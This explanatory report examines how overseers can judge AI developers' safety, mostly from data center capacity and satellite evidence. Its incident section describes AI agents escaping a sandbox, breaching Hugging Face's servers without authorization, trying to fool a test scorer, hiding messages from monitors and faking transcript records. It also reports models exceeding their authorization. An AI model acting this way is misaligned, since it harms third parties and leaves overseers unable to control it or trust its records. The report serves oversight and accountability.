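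Access to Kimi K3 let the two institutes test its safeguards as well as its capabilities. When they asked for help developing attacks, the safeguards did not stop the model from providing it.

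## How safely a model is developed

Tests of a finished model can show what it does when someone asks for help with an attack. They reveal much less about the months before release, when perhaps only the developer's staff use the model. Whether a company develops a model safely in that period depends on at least six facts. Several concern *agents*, which are models connected to software that lets them run commands and use tools on their own.

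| Part of safe development | What an overseer would ask | Evidence that answers it | What might differ outside the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Did the developer check for skills such as hacking? | Test questions, settings and results | Nothing, because a test is ordinary inference |
| Training practices | What behavior did training reward? | Training data, scoring rules, saved copies of the model | Nothing |
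| Containment | Did agents stay inside the systems assigned to them? | Network logs, alerts, transcripts | Nothing at the site, though a victim may notice an intrusion |
| Protection of weights | Who could copy the model? | Access records, simulated break-ins | Fences and guard posts |
| Internal use | What did staff do with the model before release? | Usage records, staff accounts | Nothing, because it resembles serving |
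| Willingness to stop | Does the developer halt work when a test goes badly? | Training records, internal decisions, staff accounts | A drop in power, if the chips stand idle |

For most of these questions, any physical observation is about equally likely whichever answer is true. An agent that breaks into another company's servers generates text and runs commands, as does an agent working on its assigned task, so the chips draw about the same power. A halt is slightly easier to observe, unless the developer gives the chips other work, as OpenAI largely did in August 2026.

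### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face was a failure of containment, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI have published accounts of it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet, but they could still fetch software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran for them.

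According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents began exploiting a flaw in Artifactory on July 8 to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks and found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

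Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI system that the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

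Matching records revealed the connection. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

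OpenAI could have acted weeks before agents got out. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on the Artifactory server and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call said the test could continue. On July 4, agents overloaded Artifactory, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

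A satellite or power meter would have recorded nothing useful at any of these points. Even if OpenAI's July 20 shutdown of a training service lowered power use, a meter would not have shown why.

The attack also shows why tests at release cannot replace evidence about internal use. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used, so an outsider testing OpenAI's public models would never have encountered it.

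### What investigators needed to reconstruct it

Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack from its side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Reconstructing the agents' side required access to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research.

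The researchers used two main sets of records. One came from a message board that the agents had improvised by creating folders in Artifactory and writing messages in the folder names. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other set contained about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers also spoke with nine OpenAI employees in some depth.

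With these records they could establish the agents' motive, which they could not have done from Hugging Face's logs alone. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool its automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Hugging Face's account provides another check because, like the transcripts, it indicates that the agents lost access on July 13.

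However, the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes. Every fake the researchers found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

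The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, supplied the data and could redact confidential information from the published report. The researchers said they knew of no important redactions beyond those they noted.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help, and how the behavior had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. In the six days, the researchers therefore gathered strong evidence about containment but much less about training practices.

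### Late disclosure and a shelved release

Outsiders may learn of other failures long after they happen. A complaint filed by California's attorney general on November 16 alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian government learned of the access, which involved its Medicare health insurance system, on September 10, at least ten weeks later.

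OpenAI may have known about the access and waited, or it may have discovered it later while going through old logs. In October the company said it had continued a broader review of its models' activity and notified affected organizations, which fits a late discovery. Internal alerts and staff accounts could show which happened. Server logs in Australia might help date the access, but they would not show when OpenAI learned of it.

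The same complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has independently confirmed these cases. The number is hard to compare with other developers' because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not. A developer may report no incidents because it is careful or because it has not looked for them.

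The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The evidence for the decision is those test results and the accounts of people who knew about them. Outsiders could have noticed that no model appeared in October, but a chip shortage or a change in commercial plans would have looked the same. OpenAI also had no reason to change anything at its data centers, since the chips meant for GPT-6.1 could serve an older model instead.

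### Fences and guard posts

One part of safe development, protecting a model's weights from theft, is partly physical. A thief who can walk into a data center might carry the weights off, since even a trillion-weight model would fit on a portable drive. Fences, gates and guard posts make it harder to get in, and many are visible from above.

A fence and a guarded gate are weak evidence that a site protects model weights well, because ordinary data centers have them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of sites with strong protection for weights have both, and so do 80 percent of sites with weak protection. Seeing both would raise the probability of strong protection from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. Finding either one missing would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50 percent to 20 percent. An overseer could reasonably use images to choose a badly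 guarded site to visit, but not to certify that a site protects its weights well.

A fence protects only the copies of the weights behind it. Developers may keep other copies at sites that serve users, and an intruder can copy weights over a network without going near any site. In July, the agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems through software flaws. Afterwards, OpenAI moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage, removed the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. These steps may have improved security more than another fence would have, and none of them is visible from outside.

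### Rapid expansion as a sign of haste

Another objection is that a company racing to build data centers probably also rushes its safety work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, makes a related claim. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claim.

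The objection has some merit. Competitive pressure can affect both construction and testing, and a company that breaks rules in one area may be more likely to break them in another. Images that exposed xAI's unpermitted turbines were strong evidence that it had ignored an environmental rule, and perhaps weak evidence about its attitude to rules in general.

Rapid expansion does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because all the leading developers are expanding rapidly. Anthropic, for example, expanded into Colossus 1 and later delayed a training run on safety grounds. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organizations. At rented sites, construction speed may also reflect the landlord's choices rather than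 the developer's.

The clearest signs of haste at OpenAI were the June 27 advice to let a test continue and the return to hacking tests two days after responders found the compromised server. Both are in OpenAI's incident records. Slower data center construction would not have made either decision visible, and a developer short of chips might feel more pressure to cut testing time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

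In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders examine evidence of this kind through *embedded evaluators*, researchers from other organizations who work inside a developer. Anthropic said it would let the evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

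Some outside evaluators have started working inside AI companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the details of each project.

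| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Access | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | At work |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | At work |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Model tests and intended behavior | Not settled | Early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Selected models, records and staff for four months | Agreement signed |
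| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in its largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Agreement signed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and results for six weeks | Agreement signed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside the company | Agreement signed |

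METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio has less freedom and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than what Altman described. Nobody from the four organizations can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes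 it independently. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak with other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits matter because staff accounts are some of the best evidence of internal use and willingness to stop. An employee could tell an evaluator that a manager overruled a warning, which would not appear in a transcript of the model's work. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects should reveal more about training practices, capability tests and monitoring.

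Short visits with limited access can still find serious problems. The review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems took three weeks, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring during an exercise of the same length.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work, and it already runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full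 text of reports.

An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from January 1, 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the bill, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to information that developers do not make public.

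## What a known capacity rules out

Capacity limits how much training a developer can do, because a cluster cannot perform more operations than its chips allow in the time available. An overseer who knows a site's capacity can therefore rule out some training runs without inspecting anything, though capacity reveals little about how carefully the developer works.

### The largest possible run at a site

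The maximum run at a site comes from the formula for run size, with utilization set to 100 percent. Real jobs never reach that level, so the result is a true maximum. For 100,000 H100-equivalents over 180 days (15,552,000 seconds), the calculation is:

maximum run = 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 15,552,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

A site of this capacity could not complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in six months, so if a company claimed to have done so here, the claim would be false. Most outside evidence only makes a claim more or less likely, but a known capacity can rule one out. It doesn't rule out anything below the maximum, so the site could have hosted a run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred small runs or no training at all.

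An error in the capacity estimate changes the maximum by the same factor. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the maximum lies between 2.2 × 10^27 and 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP. An overseer who wants to rule something out should use the higher figure. About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates may be off by more than this factor, so if high and low errors are equally common, even the higher figure would be too low for about one site in ten.

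The type of chip can matter more than the power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a 180-day training run there could use at most 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures from the end of November 2026 (1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents). With chips that efficient, the Huawei site would hold about 201,000 H100-equivalents, and its maximum run would be 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. An analyst who can't confirm which chips a site has should assume the most efficient ones that the owner could plausibly have obtained.

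The calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Some newer chips are faster in 4-bit formats, so a developer that managed to train in one could exceed the 8-bit maximum.

Assuming 180 days allows for a fairly long training run, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165 days. A developer that trained for a year could do twice as much computation. If the site is still growing, the analyst also has to add up the computation possible at each stage of construction. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, so a maximum based on today's chips will be too low by then.

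For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the maximum of 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP is roughly six times the largest training run Epoch AI knew of as of July 2026. That run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the cluster could match in about 73 days at 40 percent utilization. The maximum would rule out more at a smaller site, or once the largest runs have grown. If they keep growing about fivefold a year, one would exceed this site's maximum a little over a year after Grok 4.

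### Crossing a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required that the computing cost more than $100 million. The final version instead follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

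The table gives the largest run possible at sites of different sizes, and how long each site would take to pass these thresholds at a more realistic 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Maximum run in 180 days | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 15 days | 146 days |
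| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 4.5 × 10^28 | 2.4 hours | 1 day |

A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the European threshold over a weekend and the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. This conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. At the 11 percent utilization reported for xAI, the same cluster would still pass 10^26 FLOP in 53 days. But knowing the cluster's capacity doesn't establish whether the developer has actually crossed a threshold.

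Capacity is also a poor way to choose among the sites outsiders already know about, because nearly all of them are large enough. Epoch AI's database covers sites from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a 50-megawatt site could exceed 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

A very small site is easier to rule out. With fewer than about 3,200 H100-equivalents, a site cannot reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days even at full speed, and with fewer than about 325 it cannot reach 10^25. The site's owner may still have a model that passes the threshold in California's law, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, because that work can be spread across several sites over a long period.

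Some legal duties depend on facts that have nothing to do with computing. New York rewrote its frontier AI law to track California's closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version defines a "large frontier developer", which has additional obligations, by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A regulator could not determine from an exact chip count which developers have those obligations.

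Capacity would matter much more under some proposed treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute thresholds, and two of those four also prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, respectively. A limit on speed is a limit on capacity, so outside evidence can show a violation even if observers don't know what the chips are doing.

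The site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which is above both limits even if the true capacity is 1.4 times lower. But the treaty would need to specify a number format, because in 16-bit arithmetic 100,000 H100s peak at about 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second, just under the higher limit.

The strictest of the four proposals prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors clusters of as few as 16 H100s. These thresholds fit together because 16 H100s at full 8-bit speed would take almost exactly a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. But under such a treaty, governments would have to find clusters that small.

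### How much of the world's computing outsiders have found

Because a training run can span several sites, ruling out a large run altogether requires knowing about all the computing that could contribute to it. Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public attempt to find the large sites, and its coverage has grown quickly:

| Date | Estimated share of the world's AI computing | Sites |
|---|---|---|
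| November 2025 | 15 percent | 13 |
| March 2026 | 26 percent | Not given |
| September 2026 | 44 percent | 86 |
| November 2026 | 45 percent | 96 |

The first estimate compared the about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites tracked by Epoch AI with the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that had grown to 99 sites by the end of November.

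The November figure of 45 percent has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. At the low end, more than twice as much computing would be outside the database as inside it. Part of the uncertainty comes from the total amount of computing, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales. If many of the chips sold are still in warehouses, the database covers a larger share of the chips in use.

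Most of the computing missing from Epoch AI's database is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. In *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI thought it unlikely that many sites were larger than the ones it had found, even though its coverage was then only 26 percent. The database is therefore much better for judging the largest run possible at any one site than for judging a developer's total computing.

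Chip sales also limit how much computing capacity could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

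A million H100-equivalents running together at full speed could perform 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 180 days, about 60 times as much as Grok 4's training run. This is a very loose upper limit. A single hidden site of that size is implausible, because it would need about 850 megawatts of IT power even with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Hiding the same chips across a hundred ordinary-looking buildings is more plausible, although linking them for one training run would be difficult.

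Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that most AI computing is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track, but warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. A register that covered 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could still miss 202,000, twice the size of the example site. At 40 percent utilization over 180 days, that is enough for a training run five times as large as Grok 4's.

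Governments could narrow this gap by counting chips as manufacturers produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips sold before tracking began. But enough chips have already been sold to build many large clusters.

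### The smallest site outsiders can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can detect most data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much less reliable because the cooling equipment looks more ordinary.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
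| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

At the largest of these sizes, the computers would fit in about 2,000 square meters, so the cooling equipment would stand out on such a small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. If nearly every AI data center of this size had one, a cooling tower would be about 33 times as likely on such a data center as on a commercial building below that threshold, which is a likelihood ratio of about 33.

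Seeing a cooling tower is strong evidence about one suspicious building but not enough to search a whole country. Suppose, for illustration, that one small commercial building in 100,000 is an AI data center. Seeing a cooling tower on one of these buildings would raise the probability only to about 1 in 3,000. A full row of large towers would be rarer and more informative, but Koopmanschap and Barten still recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

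Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but it could come from a bitcoin mine, smelter or paper mill. Lowering the size threshold also adds many more data centers to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The only direct test behind the 10-megawatt figure is a 2025 experiment by Joshua Clymer with software that classifies buildings in satellite images. The software identified every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

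Four misses are too few to measure how quickly detection declines. If the software could identify half of all small data centers, it would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

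Detecting data centers above 10 megawatts is also not enough, because a search has to avoid false alarms as well as misses. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million it examined.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that finding sites is harder in practice than the classifier test implies. Epoch AI warns that data centers using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together consume a significant amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become unreliable at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI prioritizes larger sites, but the 10-megawatt figure better describes what a thorough search might achieve than what public databases achieve now.

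Even detecting every site above 10 megawatts would leave a gap in enforcing existing thresholds. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the European threshold in 15 days and the American thresholds in 146 days. A site with 1,000 could pass the European threshold in 146 days. An overseer who found no unknown site above 10 megawatts could rule out a hidden single-site run that used much more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, but not one that used 10^25 FLOP.

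Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment would make it impossible to fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They do not estimate how likely such sites are, and they describe concealment as under-investigated. Intelligence agencies may have detection methods that do not appear in public research, and people who work at a hidden site may report it.

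### Why the maximum means less each year

The largest training run a given set of chips can support will not change, but algorithmic progress will let developers do more with a run of that size. Barnett notes that under a treaty based on compute thresholds, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold at the data centers they monitor, and that clusters too small to monitor would begin to matter.

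Suppose that a dangerous capability now requires 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP of training, the most that 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform in 180 days. A site with 10,000 can perform only a tenth of that in the same time. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a low estimate, the smaller site will be able to train a model with that capability after about two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, a high estimate, the site will be able to do so after about seven months. For a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is much harder to detect, the waits are about four years and just over one year.

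Better chips shorten these times because the length of a training run depends on a site's computing, while detection depends on its size and power draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built two years from now would have about 2.6 times as much computing as one built today. If the computing needed to train the dangerous model also fell 3-fold each year, a 10-megawatt site could train it in about a year and a half instead of two years.

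If the leading developers' largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a small site will fall further behind even as it becomes able to train better models. Knowing a site's capacity will therefore remain useful for judging who can compete at the frontier. It will be less useful for keeping a specific skill, such as advanced hacking, out of reach, because a model can have that skill even if it is years behind the best models.

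Developers can also gain capabilities without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, including distilling a stronger model, giving a model more computing time to answer, and fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would be less than 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days at 40 percent utilization.

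Running a finished model takes even less hardware. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who already has the weights may therefore be able to use the model at a site far too small to train it, though the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work.

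## What overseers can do with capacity figures alone

Besides ruling out training runs too large for a site, overseers can use capacity estimates to check company announcements, enforce permits, compare countries, anticipate new computing capacity and decide where to send inspectors. The estimates work best for questions about the physical plant.

### Checking what companies announce

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI disputed this with an annotated satellite image. According to ITC.ua (2026), the site had enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, and Epoch AI did not expect it to reach a gigawatt until May. It also said the cooling could not support 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

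Ordinary estimation error could not explain such a large gap. Even if the estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4 and covered only IT power while Musk meant facility power, the site would have reached only about 640 megawatts. Musk was premature rather than wrong about the site's eventual size, since Epoch AI put its IT power well above a gigawatt by the end of November.

The image could test only part of Musk's post. Epoch AI agreed that the site was running and disputed its power, but a picture of cooling equipment cannot show whether the site was being used for training. The shortage of cooling also did not show how many chips were inside. Meta's 150-megawatt data center has about 1.8 kilowatts of capacity per chip. At that rate, 350 megawatts would support roughly 190,000 chips at full power, and any chips beyond that number could have been missing, switched off or running slowly.

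Construction claims are easier to check. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed this with a free satellite image taken the day before the announcement. The image showed disturbed earth inside a newly marked perimeter.

The images matched Khazna's next announcement less well. A press release of April 21, 2025, described the building's "steel structures" as complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and images from May and June showed builders still covering the foundation layer with what were probably concrete slabs. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

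The company first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase". Images could show well before the first deadline that it was unrealistic.

### Enforcing permits for visible equipment

An aerial count of gas turbines in Memphis helped lead xAI to remove some of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024, but photographs taken from a small plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

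The Federation calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" of xAI's permitting rights. The photographs are strong evidence of how many turbines there were, but whether each one needed a permit is a legal question. Mississippi, for example, has an exemption for portable turbines. A regulator would need to know which rule applied, when each turbine arrived and whether it had run.

The October image shows 12 turbines, which is within the limit of 15, but it likewise cannot establish full compliance, because an ordinary photograph does not measure the turbines' emissions or how many hours they run. Counting works best when the rule limits the number of large outdoor objects.

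### Comparing sites and countries

In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. Growth at Colossus 2 lowered the figure to about 5.5 percent by the end of the month. The ranking is secure, because the estimates would have to be wrong by a combined factor of 18 to reverse it.

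Power alone would overstate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2. Horinger has about 14 percent as much IT power, but its Huawei chips do less computing per watt. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power from its cooling equipment and its chip count from Huawei's sales, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Four buildings, three of them operating, have enough cooling for 286 megawatts. The capacities of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts) roughly agree with that. These figures support the power estimate, but they do not show which chips Huawei installed.

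Capacity figures also don't show how full the racks are. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's buildings are about 76 percent full, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

Official figures offer another check but are hard to interpret. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that local authorities put the AI computing deployed across the whole zone, which has 62 data center projects, at 146,000 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is higher, equivalent to 160,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision. The authorities are most likely using a 16-bit format, in which the campus would have about 80,000 petaflops, a little over half the zone's total.

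Comparing two sites also reveals little about their countries' total computing. Horinger has about 3 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database were Chinese. National totals also include smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's current total much higher, at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects remote access alone to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The two totals may refer to different dates, but they differ too much to be useful for judging small changes in the balance between countries.

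Even an accurate comparison of two countries' computing power would not show the gap in capability between their AI models. The Institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet it puts leading Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. It attributes part of China's success to distillation.

### Gaining warning time

Large data centers take many months to build, so images can show new capacity before anyone can use it. Builders at Horinger began clearing land in October 2023, and Epoch AI judged the first building operational 20 months later. An overseer watching the site could have used that time to ask who would use the data center or to prepare rules for it.

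That warning may be getting shorter. A Huawei building in Wuhu took about nine months to build, compared with 18 to 24 for similar projects, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров*. Huawei says it can deliver more than 90 percent of the mechanical and electrical systems preassembled. Epoch AI estimates that a building at Wuhu takes about 18 months to become fully operational, so the nine months may cover only construction. In Inner Mongolia, the developer Envision built the first 120 megawatts of its Galaxy campus in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

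Growth at other sites also affects how useful a warning is. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record grows about sixfold in 18 months, so a planned site opening then would need about six times the computing capacity of today's largest just to match the record.

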